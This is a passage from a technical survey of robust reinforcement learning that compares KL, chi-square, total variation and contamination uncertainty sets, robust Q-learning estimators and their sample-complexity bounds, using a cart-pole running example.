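As the radius grows, the best temperature falls towards zero and the opponent concentrates on the worst next state. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the opponent can make any possible next state certain once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal model. The task then reduces to planning for the worst path that the simulator could produce, and increasing the radius further has no effect. In the example, p_min is 0.1, so the threshold is a radius of about 2.30.

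The chi-square divergence, Σ (q(s′) − p(s′))² / p(s′), measures squared changes relative to the nominal probabilities. Its worst case depends on the mean and variance of the clipped values:

lowest average = max over τ of { E[min(V, τ)] − √(ρ Var[min(V, τ)]) }.

At a radius of 0.2, the best τ is 10, so clipping has no effect. The nominal variance is 9.64, so the worst case is 7.4 − √(0.2 × 9.64), or about 6.01.

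Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation without clipping fails at larger radii because it can make probabilities negative. For a radius of 4, this shortcut gives 1.19, based on a distribution that assigns the steady pole a probability of −0.34. The correct answer is 1.86, with τ at about 6.76. Huang and colleagues write the dual in a different but equivalent form and warn that the positive part must be kept for the same reason.

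### What the four sets require and permit

| Set | Worst case at radius 0.2 | Radius at which the worst case reaches 0 | What the learner must find | Where probability can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-contamination | 5.92 | 1 | Lowest value over all states | Any state |
| Total variation | 5.40 | 0.9 | Lowest value over all states, and a threshold for each state and action | Any state |
| KL | 5.25 | 2.30 | A temperature for each state and action | Next states the simulator can produce |
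| Chi-square | 6.01 | 9 | A threshold for each state and action | Next states the simulator can produce |

The second and third columns refer to the running example. They illustrate a warning from Huang and colleagues that equal radii need not describe comparable disturbances. At radius 0.2, KL is the most conservative of the four, yet it needs more than twice the radius that total variation does to make the fall certain. Pinsker's inequality, which Wang and Zou cite, gives one conversion. Every KL ball of radius ρ fits inside a total variation ball of radius √(ρ/2), so a KL ball of radius 0.2 fits inside a total variation ball of radius 0.32. The conversion is loose, since total variation at 0.32 would lower the example's value to 4.2, well below the 5.25 for KL at 0.2.

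The lowest value over all states is easy to find in a table but hard to find in a continuous state space. The lowest value in a batch of samples can be too high, because the batch may miss the state with the lowest value. In some tasks, the lowest value is known in advance. For example, if no reward is negative and a fallen pole ends the episode with no further reward, the lowest value is 0 and the program can insert it directly.

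The learner also has to estimate and store the thresholds or temperatures. For total variation, Jiao and Li store two thresholds and one probability for each state-action pair. For the coarse cart-pole, this adds 60,000 numbers to the 20,000 in the Q-table, which is still far fewer than the 200 million entries of a stored model.

### Jumps that no machine could make

Contamination and total variation let the opponent send the system to any state in one step, however far away. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone in a gust of wind. The wind can push it to a nearby position but not to the other side of the map. They also describe a grid with a cliff along one edge. A walker next to the cliff should worry about being blown over it, while a walker several squares away cannot fall in a single step. The contamination update nevertheless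 charges both of them for the fall. (Hwang and Hong propose adjacent contamination, which restricts the opponent to states that some action can reach from the current one.)

The charge is also exactly the same for both walkers, and this has a consequence for the policy. Under contamination the robust Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − R) E[V] + γR min V.

The last term adds the same constant to every reward, so it does not change which policy is best. Without it, the equation is the ordinary Bellman equation for the nominal simulator with discount factor γ(1 − R). The robust optimal policy under contamination is therefore the ordinary optimal policy for this smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.2, the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to fewer than 5. A cart-pole controller with such a short horizon may keep the pole upright while the cart drifts slowly towards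 the end of the track.

Contamination can still help, because a short-sighted policy depends less on long-range predictions that the simulator may get wrong. But the robust Q-values can look suitably pessimistic even when the policy has learned nothing about which actions leave a margin for error. Wang, Gadot and colleagues reject the contamination set as too conservative in practice, because the opponent can take the system to any state. Total variation distinguishes better between actions when the simulator is random, because its threshold varies with the state and action, so an action with a wide spread of outcomes can lose more value than a safe one.

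### When the simulator is deterministic

KL and chi-square sets exclude impossible jumps, but they also exclude every other transition that has zero probability in the simulator. If the opponent gives such a transition any positive probability, the ratio in the KL formula has a zero denominator and the divergence is infinite. The same happens with chi-square. Within either set, the opponent can raise the fallen pole's probability above 0.1, but if the simulated pole could never fall from that state, the average could not drop below the wobbling pole's value of 6 at any radius.

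The extreme case is a deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo. It gives one next state probability 1 and every other state probability 0, so a KL or chi-square ball of any finite radius contains only the simulator itself. The dual formulas show the same result. With a single next state s′, the expression inside the KL dual becomes V(s′) − λρ, which is highest at λ = 0, where it equals V(s′). In the chi-square dual, a single value has no variance, so nothing is subtracted. In both cases the robust Bellman operator is identical to the ordinary one, so training with either ball adds no robustness.

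This failure is easy to miss because the program accepts a radius and runs without an error, but raising the radius has no effect. The ball around a deterministic simulator of a 1.9-metre pole excludes a 2.1-metre pole, even if the two poles' angles end up only a hundredth of a degree apart. Theorems about KL sets often exclude this case by assumption. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) assumes that the simulator gives every next state a positive probability, and Huang and colleagues assume a probability density with a positive lower bound over the whole state space.

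Total variation does not help either. Around a deterministic simulator, moving at most σ of the probability means keeping at least 1 − σ on the simulator's next state and placing the rest anywhere. This is the contamination set with R = σ, so the robust policy is again the ordinary one with discount factor γ(1 − σ). The radius affects the policy only by shortening the horizon.

### Adding noise, and what it costs

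The usual remedy is to make the simulator random. Wang, Gadot and colleagues, who train against an estimated KL worst case, added Gaussian noise to the cart-pole's state after each deterministic step. For the walking robots of the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated tasks, they added the noise to the action instead, because a random change to the state might produce a physically invalid one.

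Noise gives the opponent something to reweight, but it needs to be about as large as the modelling error it is supposed to cover. Suppose the 1.9-metre simulator puts the pole at 4 degrees and the real 2.1-metre pole ends up at 3 degrees, with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation added to both. The KL divergence between the two is the squared gap divided by twice the variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the divergence is 0.5, and a ball of moderate size covers the longer pole. If it is 0.1 degrees, the divergence is 50. The same change raises the chi-square divergence from 1.7 to about 10⁴³. The real machine must be noisy too, because in a continuous state space a perfectly deterministic pole lies outside every KL ball around the noisy simulator.

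Because of this noise, even at the centre of the ball the policy learns to control a machine that shakes by a degree at every step, which may require wider margins or slower movement than the real machine needs. The engineer also has to decide how much noise to add and to which variables, which again means judging what might be wrong with the simulator. Action noise avoids invalid states but covers less, because it can produce only next states that some action could have produced. A robot with a longer thigh may reach states that no action of the simulated robot leads to, and no finite KL radius covers them.

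On the walking tasks, Wang, Gadot and colleagues trained policies with zero-mean noise and tested them with the mean shifted, a change that a KL ball contains if it is large enough. The robust policies lost less performance than the non-robust ones. They also generally did better when joint damping, thigh length or torso length changed, although the theory does not cover those changes. On the task where the walker has to run, however, the robust policy earned less reward than the non-robust one in the unaltered simulator. Both policies trained with the same noise, so this loss comes from planning for the worst case and is in addition to any loss the noise causes.

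A different distance can make the noise unnecessary. The Wasserstein distance, which Huang and colleagues include alongside total variation, KL and chi-square, multiplies each amount of probability by how far it moves through the state space. A ball with a radius of half a degree around a deterministic simulator contains every pole angle within half a degree of the simulated one. Long jumps remain possible but expensive: the opponent could also move 5 per cent of the probability by ten degrees. The dual is

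lowest average = max over η ≥ 0 of { E[min over y of (V(y) + η × distance from s′ to y)] − ηρ }.

The inner minimum is difficult to compute because it requires a search over the whole state space for every sampled next state s′. The engineer must also decide how a degree of tilt compares with a centimetre of cart position. Other researchers have designed sets around value approximation, including double-sampling sets and the integral-probability-metric sets in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025). Integral-probability-metric sets limit how much the average of any function in a chosen class may change.

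## Learning robust values from one simulator's samples

All four worst-case formulas contain an expectation under the nominal model, but a learner has only samples from that model. The obvious approach is to compute the worst case around the observed frequencies instead of the nominal probabilities, which gives a plug-in estimate. This estimate is too high on average for total variation, KL and chi-square sets, and the model-free methods differ mainly in how they deal with this error.

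### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

In the running example with a total variation radius of 0.2, the correct worst-case value is 5.4. Suppose the program draws a single next state. The observed frequencies then put all the probability on that state, and the opponent moves 0.2 of it to the fallen pole. The estimate is 8 if the draw is a steady pole, 4.8 if it is a wobbling one and 0 if it is a fallen one. The average of these estimates, weighted by the simulator's probabilities, is 5.92.

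The opponent should take all of its 0.2 from the steady pole. When the program draws only wobbling poles, the opponent has to take the 0.2 from them instead, though they are already the worse outcome. This happens less often with more draws, and the average estimate falls from 5.61 with two draws to 5.45 with four and 5.41 with eight.

The error is larger for KL. As with a deterministic simulator, the ball around a single observed state contains nothing else, so the estimate is V(s′). This averages the nominal 7.4, while the correct value at radius 0.2 is 5.25. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* that the one-sample robust update is then identical to ordinary Q-learning. The same is true of chi-square.

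The direction of the error follows from the robust value being convex in the nominal probabilities. For total variation, each threshold τ gives a formula that is linear in these probabilities, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. For KL, the formula contains minus the logarithm of an expectation, which is convex. For chi-square, the formula subtracts the standard deviation, which is concave in the probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of a noisy estimate is, on average, at least as high as the function at the estimate's mean. Observed frequencies are right on average, so the plug-in value is never too low on average. Errors in this direction are unsafe because they make risky actions look better than they are.

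Contamination is the exception because its worst-case formula is linear in the nominal probabilities, so one sample gives an unbiased estimate. When R = σ, plugging one sample into the total variation formula gives this same formula, which is why 5.92 was the contamination value in the previous section. A program that did this at every update would therefore converge with no sign of an error, but to the contamination values instead of the total variation values.

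### Contraction, noise and bias

The convergence proofs share a pattern. Let Q* be the robust Q-function and T the robust Bellman operator. After an update with step size η, the error in the updated entry is

new error = (1 − η) × old error + η × [(TQ − Q*) + bias + noise].

The proof controls the three terms in the bracket separately.

- **Contraction.** Since TQ* = Q*, the term TQ − Q* is at most γ times the largest error anywhere in the table. It pulls the table towards Q*.
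- **Noise.** This is the difference between one random target and its average. It has mean zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance must stay bounded relative to the size of the Q-values. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that an entry can travel any distance from its starting value, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the accumulated noise dies out. Steps of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on satisfy both conditions.
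- **Bias.** Averaging does not remove it. If every target is too high by b, the Q-values can end up too high by b/(1 − γ).

The last quantity can be large. With γ = 0.9, overestimating the next-state value by 0.52 raises the target by 0.468. If this happened at every state and action, the Q-values would end up 4.68 too high. A proof of exact convergence therefore has to show that the bias is zero or shrinks to zero.

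### One sample, with a set that makes it unbiased

Roy and colleagues obtained unbiased targets in 2017 by relaxing the uncertainty set. They describe each permitted distribution as the nominal one plus a displacement x, taken from a region such as a ball. The entries of x must add up to zero, and no resulting probability may be negative. The learner cannot check for negative probabilities because it does not know the nominal ones, so Roy and colleagues drop that requirement. In terms of rewards (they use costs), their target is

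r(s, a) + γV(s′) + γ × [the lowest Σ x(s′) V(s′) over x in the relaxed region].

The last term depends on the current table but not on the sample, and V(s′) is an unbiased estimate of the nominal average, so the target is unbiased for the relaxed set.

The relaxed set can contain invalid distributions. Suppose the simulator gives the steady, wobbling and fallen poles probabilities of 0, 0.9 and 0.1, with an average value of 5.4, and the region is a ball of radius 0.1 in Euclidean distance. The lowest average over the relaxed set is 4.69, but it requires a probability of −0.066 for the steady pole. The lowest average over valid distributions is 4.98.

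Negative probabilities also weaken the contraction. The proof for exact value iteration uses the fact that averaging cannot enlarge a difference, which holds when the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Here the absolute weights add up to 1.13. Roy and colleagues let β be the largest distance from a relaxed displacement to the nearest valid one, adding up absolute differences. If γ(1 + β) < 1, their method converges with probability 1, and its error is at most

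γβ / (1 − γ(1 + β))

times the largest robust Q-value. With γ = 0.99, β must be below about 0.0101, and even β = 0.005 permits an error of 98 per cent. In the example β is at least 0.13, so the condition fails for any γ above 0.89. Convergence is exact if β = 0, which requires every nominal probability to be far enough from zero. Few simulators satisfy this, since most states cannot follow directly from most others.

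Wang and Zou removed the discount condition in 2021 by using contamination. Their robust Q-learning follows a single trajectory and changes one line of the ordinary algorithm:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [r(s, a) + γ(1 − R)V(s′) + γR min V].

With a reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and R = 0.2, the target is 8.2, 5.32 or 1, depending on the next state. The average is 6.33, which equals 1 + 0.9 × 5.92. Every distribution in the set is a valid probability distribution, so the operator contracts by a factor of γ and the method works with any discount factor below 1. The algorithm needs no memory beyond the Q-table.

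Wang and Zou prove that the table converges to the robust Q-function with probability 1 under the usual step-size conditions. They also bound the error after a finite number of steps, and the number of samples required is of the same order as in a 2020 analysis of ordinary Q-learning. The finite-time bound requires the run to be uniformly ergodic, meaning that the influence of its starting state decays at a geometric rate. These guarantees cover a weak kind of robustness, because the contamination policy is the ordinary policy for a shorter horizon.

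### Batches that cancel the bias

Liu and colleagues return to KL and remove the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo, a technique that combines estimates from batches of different sizes. It requires generative access, because one update may need many next states from the same state and action. Each update has four steps:

1. The program draws a random level N, which equals n with probability ψ(1 − ψ)ⁿ for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The parameter ψ lies between 0 and ½.
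2. It draws 2ᴺ⁺¹ next states.
3. It computes three plug-in worst cases: one from the whole batch, one from the odd-numbered draws and one from the even-numbered draws.
4. It subtracts the average of the two half-batch estimates from the whole-batch estimate, divides the difference by the probability of level N, and adds V(s′) for the first draw.

To see why this works, let aₙ be the average plug-in estimate from 2ⁿ draws. Before the division, the difference at level n averages aₙ₊₁ − aₙ. Dividing by the probability of the level exactly offsets how rarely the level comes up, so the expected correction over all levels is

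(a₁ − a₀) + (a₂ − a₁) + (a₃ − a₂) + …

The other terms cancel, leaving the limit of aₙ minus a₀. The limit is the correct worst-case value. For KL, a₀ is the average of V(s′), and step 4 adds it back. The estimate is therefore unbiased, although every plug-in value in it is biased. Liu and colleagues also bound the estimate's variance, and use this bound and the contraction to prove convergence to the robust Q-function.

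The expected number of samples is infinite. In the borderline case ψ = ½, level 0 comes up half the time and takes two draws, so it adds one draw to the average. Level 1 comes up a quarter of the time and takes four draws, which adds another. Every level adds one more, so the total grows without limit. With ψ below ½, as the theorem requires, each level adds more than the one before. A larger ψ would make big batches rarer, but step 4 would then divide by smaller probabilities, which raises the variance.

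Each update still finishes because N is always finite. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a shop that stocks up to ten items, with a KL radius of 1. It used about 2.96 million samples with ψ = 0.49 and 0.82 million with ψ = 0.6, which the theorem doesn't cover, and found the same policy both times. The robust policy restocks to seven items whenever four or fewer are left, while the ordinary policy restocks to eight only once stock falls to two. The theorem's condition seems stricter than necessary for this problem, but the experiment doesn't show that a larger ψ is safe in general.

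Wang, Zou and Wang cap the level so that the expected number of draws is finite. They set ψ = ½ and choose a threshold N_max. If the random level is above N_max, the program draws one next state and makes no correction. Otherwise it proceeds as before, with one additional draw for the starting term. An update then takes N_max + 2 draws on average.

The cap brings back some bias because the sum stops early. The capped estimate has the same expected value as a plug-in estimate from 2 to the power of N_max + 1 draws. With N_max = 10, it has the same bias as a 2,048-draw estimate but uses an average of 12 draws. Wang, Zou and Wang prove that the bias shrinks roughly as N_max × 2 to the power of −N_max/2, while the variance grows only in proportion to N_max. For T rounds of updates, they set N_max to 2 log₂ T, which is about 40 for a million rounds.

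The proof splits the error into two parts, the distance from the table to the fixed point of the slightly biased operator and the distance from that fixed point to the robust Q-function. The table approaches the fixed point, so the first part shrinks, and the second is at most bias/(1 − γ). This gives a finite-time guarantee for total variation, chi-square and KL, with no restriction on the radius. Earlier finite-time results for model-free KL methods required a small radius.

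Wang, Zou and Wang start from V(s′) for all three sets, but the total variation version needs a different starting term. Starting from V(s′) restores a₀ for KL and chi-square, whereas for total variation a₀ is the average of (1 − σ)V(s′) + σ min V. In the running example, the estimate that starts from V(s′) averages 7.4 + 5.4 − 5.92 = 6.88 in the limit, and raising the threshold does not remove the error. Starting from the one-sample total variation estimate gives the correct 5.4.

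Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether batch methods are model-free. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, argue that drawing many next states for each update in effect estimates the transition probabilities. Batch methods still qualify under the definition based on memory, because they discard each batch after using it, but they cannot learn from a single trajectory.

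### Running averages at different speeds

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, replace the batch with running averages. Their method covers a family of divergences that includes chi-square and has KL as a limiting case. For chi-square, it uses another form of the dual:

lowest average = max over η of { η − √(1 + ρ) × √E[(η − V)₊²] }.

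Here η is the unknown number in the dual, no longer a step size, and (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The radius ρ follows the previous section's convention, so it is twice theirs. In the running example with ρ = 0.2, the best η is about 14.34, and the formula gives 6.01, as before.

A single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation inside the square root but not of the root itself. The program therefore has to average first and take the root afterwards. For every state-action pair it stores two running averages, A for (η − V(s′))₊ and B for its square, along with η and the Q-value. Each new sample triggers three kinds of update:

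- A and B move quickly towards the new sample's values.
- η moves more slowly in the direction that increases the dual formula. The slope is 1 − √(1 + ρ) × A/√B.
- Q(s, a) moves slowest of all, towards r(s, a) + γ[η − √(1 + ρ) × √B].

The different speeds come from the step sizes. At the nth update they are 1/(1 + n^0.6) for the averages, 1/(1 + n^0.8) for η and 1/(1 + n) for the Q-value. After 10,000 updates the averages move about 40 times as fast as the Q-value, and this ratio keeps growing. (One condition in the paper states the order of the step sizes backwards, but its examples and its main convergence condition have them this way round.)

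The proof relies on this separation. η and the table hardly move while the averages adjust, so the averages settle near their correct values for the current η and table. With the averages settled and the table still nearly fixed, η approaches the best value for the current table. The Q-update therefore gets closer to an exact robust Bellman update. Some bias remains at every finite step, but it shrinks to zero. Liang and colleagues prove convergence with probability 1 but give no rate. They write out the proof for the case where every pair updates at every step, and rely on an older result to extend it to a single trajectory.

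Liang and colleagues tested their method on a small grid in which a robot walks to a goal beside water while wind sometimes pushes it in a random direction. The wind blew with probability 0.5 in training and up to 0.9 in testing. More robust policies walked further from the water and took longer to arrive. Wang and Zou's contamination method mostly performed like the non-robust one, and sometimes worse in strong wind, even with the best of several values of R. Liang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, though a shortened horizon would also explain why the contamination method's policy resembled an ordinary one. In an option-pricing test, Liang and colleagues' method converged with about 100,000 samples, whereas a version of Liu and colleagues' method adapted to the same sets needed about 10 million.

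Wang and Zhang avoid searching for η altogether by approximating the KL worst case. For a small radius δ,

lowest average ≈ E[V] − √(2δ Var[V]).

In the running example, this gives 5.44 at radius 0.2 (the correct value is 5.25) and 6.78 at radius 0.02 (the correct value is 6.76). The program keeps fast running averages of V(s′) and V(s′)², computes the standard deviation from them, and updates the Q-values more slowly. Each round samples one next state for every state-action pair, so the method needs generative access.

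The table provably converges to the solution of the approximate equation, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n rounds. If every state has a unique best action, the error also follows a normal distribution in the limit, so one can put confidence intervals around the learned values. But the solution of the approximate equation differs from the robust Q-function by at most γδ/(1 − γ) times the spread of the approximate Q-values, and more data does not reduce this difference.

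The proof also requires γ(1 + √(2δ)) < 1, much like the condition in Roy and colleagues' theorem. The radius δ must therefore be below about 0.00005 when γ = 0.99, and below about 0.006 when γ = 0.9. The guarantee does not apply to most practical radii, which are larger than this, but Wang and Zhang say that the results often hold for much larger radii and support this with an experiment.

### Redirecting the simulator's samples

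Jiao and Li (March 2025, revised October 2026) work with total variation and change the sample instead of the formula. Their program sometimes replaces the simulator's next state with the lowest-value state, so that the result has the worst-case distribution and an ordinary Q-learning update can use it.

For each state and action, the rule needs the threshold τ from the total variation formula, the value at which the opponent's budget σ runs out. Formally, the probability of a value above τ is less than σ, and the probability of a value of at least τ is σ or more. For each next state s′:

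- If V(s′) is below τ, the program keeps s′.
- If V(s′) is above τ, it replaces s′ with the lowest-value state.
- If V(s′) equals τ, it replaces s′ with probability [σ − P(V > τ)] / P(V = τ), where P refers to the nominal model.

In the running example with σ = 0.2, the threshold is 10, and no next state is worth more than that. The steady pole has probability 0.5, so the program redirects it with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and leaves wobbling and fallen poles alone. This gives the worst-case probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and an average next-state value of exactly 5.4. Because the program redirects only the best outcomes, this average is lower than the contamination value of 5.92, which would result from redirecting every next state with probability 0.2 whatever its value. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the targets average 1 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.86.

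#### Estimating the threshold

The program does not know the nominal probabilities, so it has to estimate the threshold, and a small error in that estimate can cause a large error in the average. With a threshold of 9.99, it would redirect every steady pole and the average would fall to 2.4, whereas with 10.01 it would redirect none and the average would stay at 7.4.

Jiao and Li therefore use two thresholds, one on each side of the correct one. The program keeps next states with values up to the lower threshold, redirects those above the upper threshold, and redirects those in between with a fixed probability. It calculates that probability from the observed shares of next states above each threshold. With thresholds of 9.99 and 10.01, the shares are about 0.5 and 0, so the program redirects with probability (0.2 − 0)/(0.5 − 0) = 0.4. The exact position of the thresholds no longer matters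 much, as long as the values between them are close together.

The program finds the two thresholds by bisection. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 10, and the search starts with the interval from −0.1 to 10. The program collects a fixed number of next states from the pair and counts how many have values above the midpoint. If their share is larger than σ, the correct threshold must be higher, and the midpoint becomes the new lower threshold. If the share is smaller, the midpoint becomes the new upper threshold. In the example, the share above the first midpoint, 4.95, is about 0.9, more than σ, so the lower threshold rises to 4.95. The share above the next midpoint, 7.475, is about 0.5, and the lower threshold rises again. Ten halvings narrow the interval to less than 0.01.

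#### Why learning proceeds in stages

Because the correct threshold shifts with the value table, the program divides the run into stages and freezes the value tables it needs during each one. In stage k, it uses every sample from the trajectory twice:

1. It redirects the sample according to thresholds from stage k − 1, then updates the Q-table using the value table from the end of stage k − 2.
2. It uses the original, unredirected next state in the bisection for the value table from the end of stage k − 1. The resulting thresholds serve in stage k + 1.

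At the end of the stage, the algorithm computes a new value table from the best Q-value in each state. Because of the two-stage delay, it never uses a sample to set the threshold that determines whether that sample is redirected. Otherwise, the same random fluctuation could affect both the threshold and the update, and the noise would no longer have mean zero.

The theorem covers any radius between 0 and 1 and any discount factor of at least ½, if the trajectory is uniformly ergodic. With enough samples, every entry of the Q-table is within ε of its robust value with high probability. The error shrinks as 1/√t over t steps, the same rate as for ordinary Q-learning. Jiao and Li contrast this with a 2023 method by Yang and colleagues, which also learns from a single trajectory but adjusts a dual variable. The chi-square version of that method has a proven rate of 1/t^⅓. The comparison is only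 suggestive because the two results concern different uncertainty sets.

#### How the proof handles a changing worst case

Jiao and Li split the error at the end of a stage into error inherited from earlier stages, sampling noise and resampling bias. The inherited error needs the most care, because the worst-case distribution p for an old value table V can differ from the worst-case distribution p* for the correct table V*. Since p* gives V* its lowest average, replacing p* with p cannot lower the average of V*. The old table's worst-case value minus the correct one is therefore at least the average of V − V* under p. Similarly, because p gives V its lowest average, the difference is at most the average of V − V* under p*. Neither average exceeds the largest error in V in absolute value, so the discount factor shrinks the inherited error from stage to stage.

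Resampling bias comes from errors in the thresholds and in the redirection probability. If a steady pole appears in 48 per cent of draws instead of 50, the program redirects with probability 0.417 and the average becomes 5.32 instead of 5.4. Using more data in each bisection step shrinks these errors at the same square-root rate as the sampling noise, so the bias does not slow overall convergence.

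The schedule seems designed more for the proof than for practice. The first stage learns only the immediate rewards, because the value table in its target is all zeros, yet it takes more than a third of all the samples. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires more than 1,300 stages. The redirection rule does not depend on this schedule, and a shorter first stage might well work better, but the theorem would not cover it.

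### Asymptotic and finite-time guarantees

An asymptotic theorem shows that the error goes to zero if learning continues forever, but it does not give the rate. After a million updates, an error of 1/√n is 0.001, while an error of 1/log n is still about 0.07. A finite-time theorem gives a number of samples after which the error is below ε with high probability or on average. Wang and Zhang's central limit theorem gives a rate and the shape of the error for large n, but no number of rounds after which the approximation is reliable.

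| Method | Uncertainty set | Samples for one update | What the values converge to | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Nominal model plus a displacement | One | Approximate robust values | Asymptotic |
| Wang and Zou | Contamination | One, from a single trajectory | Robust values | Asymptotic and finite-time |
| Liu and colleagues | KL | A random batch with infinite mean size | Robust values | Asymptotic |
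| Wang, Zou and Wang | Total variation, chi-square, KL | A random batch with finite mean size | Robust values, up to a bias set by the threshold | Finite-time |
| Liang and colleagues | A family including chi-square | One, from a single trajectory | Robust values | Asymptotic |
| Wang and Zhang | KL with a small radius | One, with generative access | Approximate robust values | Asymptotic, with a rate |
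| Jiao and Li | Total variation | One, from a single trajectory | Robust values | Finite-time |

The finite-time theorems require more information in advance. Wang, Zou and Wang choose the step size and threshold from the planned number of rounds. Wang and Zou's finite-time step size depends on the mixing time. Jiao and Li's program needs the long-run share of the rarest state-action pair to set its step sizes and the number of samples in each bisection step. An engineer seldom knows these quantities before the run and would have to guess or estimate them from a trial run. Liang and colleagues' step sizes depend only on how many updates have taken place, so their method can start without this information, but their theorem does not give a stopping point.

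## How many samples each method needs

The baseline is ordinary learning, where a model-based method with generative access to a correct simulator needs about SA·H³/ε² samples to find a policy within ε of the best one. Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Unless stated otherwise, bounds in this section omit constants and logarithms.

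The factor SA is there because a table stores a separate entry for each state-action pair, so each pair needs its own samples. The factor 1/ε² is there because the error of an average of n samples shrinks as 1/√n, so halving ε takes four times as many samples. Values can be as large as the horizon H, so the variance of a next-state value can be of order H², and the number of samples grows with that variance. An error in one update can also recur at about H later steps, so each update has to be H times more accurate, which takes another factor of H² in samples. This simple count gives H⁴, but the best bound is H³ because the next-state values cannot vary by their full range at every step of a run.

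Bounds for robust learning also depend on the radius, written σ for total variation and ρ for chi-square and KL. KL bounds also contain p, the smallest nonzero transition probability in the simulator. When the samples come from a single trajectory, 1/μ replaces SA, where μ is the long-run fraction of time the trajectory spends on its least-visited state-action pair. 1/μ equals SA if the trajectory visits all pairs equally often, and is larger otherwise. The single-trajectory bounds also have a separate term that contains the mixing time t.

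### The bounds side by side

Later papers summarise some of the bounds below. Chen and colleagues present the 2023 theorems of Shi and colleagues on robust value iteration with an estimated model. Jiao and Li list the bounds of Panaganti and Kalathil and of Yang and colleagues. Wang, Bastian and colleagues list Wang and Zou's contamination bound and a 2025 KL bound for s-rectangular sets by Li, Wang and Si.

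| Uncertainty set | Method | Data access | Memory | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary, model-based | Generative | S²A | SA·H³/ε² |
| None | Ordinary Q-learning | Generative | SA | SA·H⁴/ε² |
| Contamination | Wang and Zou, 2021, model-free | Single trajectory, equal visits | SA | SA·H⁵/ε² |
| Total variation | Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022, model-based | Generative | S²A | S²A·H⁴/ε² |
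| Total variation | Shi and colleagues, 2023, model-based | Generative | S²A | SA·H²·min(H, 1/σ)/ε² |
| Chi-square | Shi and colleagues, 2023, model-based | Generative | S²A | SA·H³·(1 + H·max(√ρ, ρ))/ε² |
| Chi-square | Yang and colleagues, 2023, model-free | Single trajectory | SA | H⁹(H⁶ + t³)/(μ⁹ε³) |
| Total variation, chi-square | Wang, Zou and Wang, 2024, model-free | Generative | SA | SA·H⁵/ε² |
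| KL | Wang, Zou and Wang, 2024, model-free | Generative | SA | SA·H⁵/(p²ε²) |
| KL | Li, Wang and Si, 2025, model-based | Generative | S²A | SA·H⁴/(pε²) |
| Total variation | Jiao and Li, 2026, model-free | Generative | SA | SA·H³·min(H, 1/σ)/ε² |
| Total variation | Jiao and Li, 2026, model-free | Single trajectory | SA | H³·min(H, 1/σ)/(με²) + tH/μ |
| KL, ρ up to 1 | Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026, model-based | Generative | S²A | SA·H³·(1 + min(e^(ρ/p), √ρ/p, 1/p) + H√ρ)/ε² |
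| KL, ρ at least log(1/p) | Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026, model-based | Generative | S²A | SA/p |

### A worked case for total variation

As an example, a problem with 500 states and two actions in each has 1,000 state-action pairs. If γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so an ε of 0.5 is 5 per cent of the maximum. With a radius of 0.2, the best model-based bound is then 1,000 × 10² × 5 / 0.25, or 2 million samples. The table also shows the results for γ = 0.99 with everything else unchanged.

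| Method | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, model-based (Shi and colleagues) | 2 million | 200 million |
| Ordinary, model-based | 4 million | 4 billion |
| Robust Q-learning (Jiao and Li) | 20 million | 20 billion |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 40 million | 400 billion |
| Threshold multilevel Monte Carlo (Wang, Zou and Wang) | 400 million | 40 trillion |

These figures show how upper bounds scale. They are not measurements, and a method may need far fewer samples than its bound. In the case with γ = 0.9, Panaganti and Kalathil's bound is 20 billion samples, 10,000 times the newer model-based bound. Most of that difference comes from a better proof, since Shi and colleagues' theorem covers any sufficiently accurate planning method that uses the estimated model.

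The omitted factors can also be very large. For the case with γ = 0.9 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the logarithms in Jiao and Li's theorem multiply the 20 million by more than 170,000, giving over 3 trillion samples before the theorem's unspecified constant is included. The logarithm in the model-based theorem contributes a factor of only about 21. None of these numbers is suitable as a data budget.

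The bounds also measure different errors. The model-based ones limit how far the policy's robust value falls below the optimum, while Jiao and Li bound the error in every Q-value, and Wang, Zou and Wang bound the expected squared error of the least accurate Q-value. If every Q-value is within 0.5 of its correct value and γ = 0.9, the general conversion only guarantees a policy within 2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 10 of the optimum, which is true of any policy. Guaranteeing a policy within 0.5 this way requires Q-values accurate to 0.025, which takes 400 times as much data, or 8 billion samples for Jiao and Li's method. The conversion may be loose here, but going by the theorems alone, the gap between the two approaches is larger than the tenfold gap in the table.

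### Why a larger radius can reduce the number of samples

The robust model-based figure is lower than the ordinary one, which seems odd for a harder-sounding problem. The reason is that a total variation opponent narrows the range of values. Let M be the highest robust value of any state and m the lowest. From any state, the opponent can redirect a share σ of the probability to the lowest-value state, so the worst-case average is at most (1 − σ)M + σm. Rewards are at most 1, which gives

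M ≤ 1 + γ[(1 − σ)M + σm], and hence M − m ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)).

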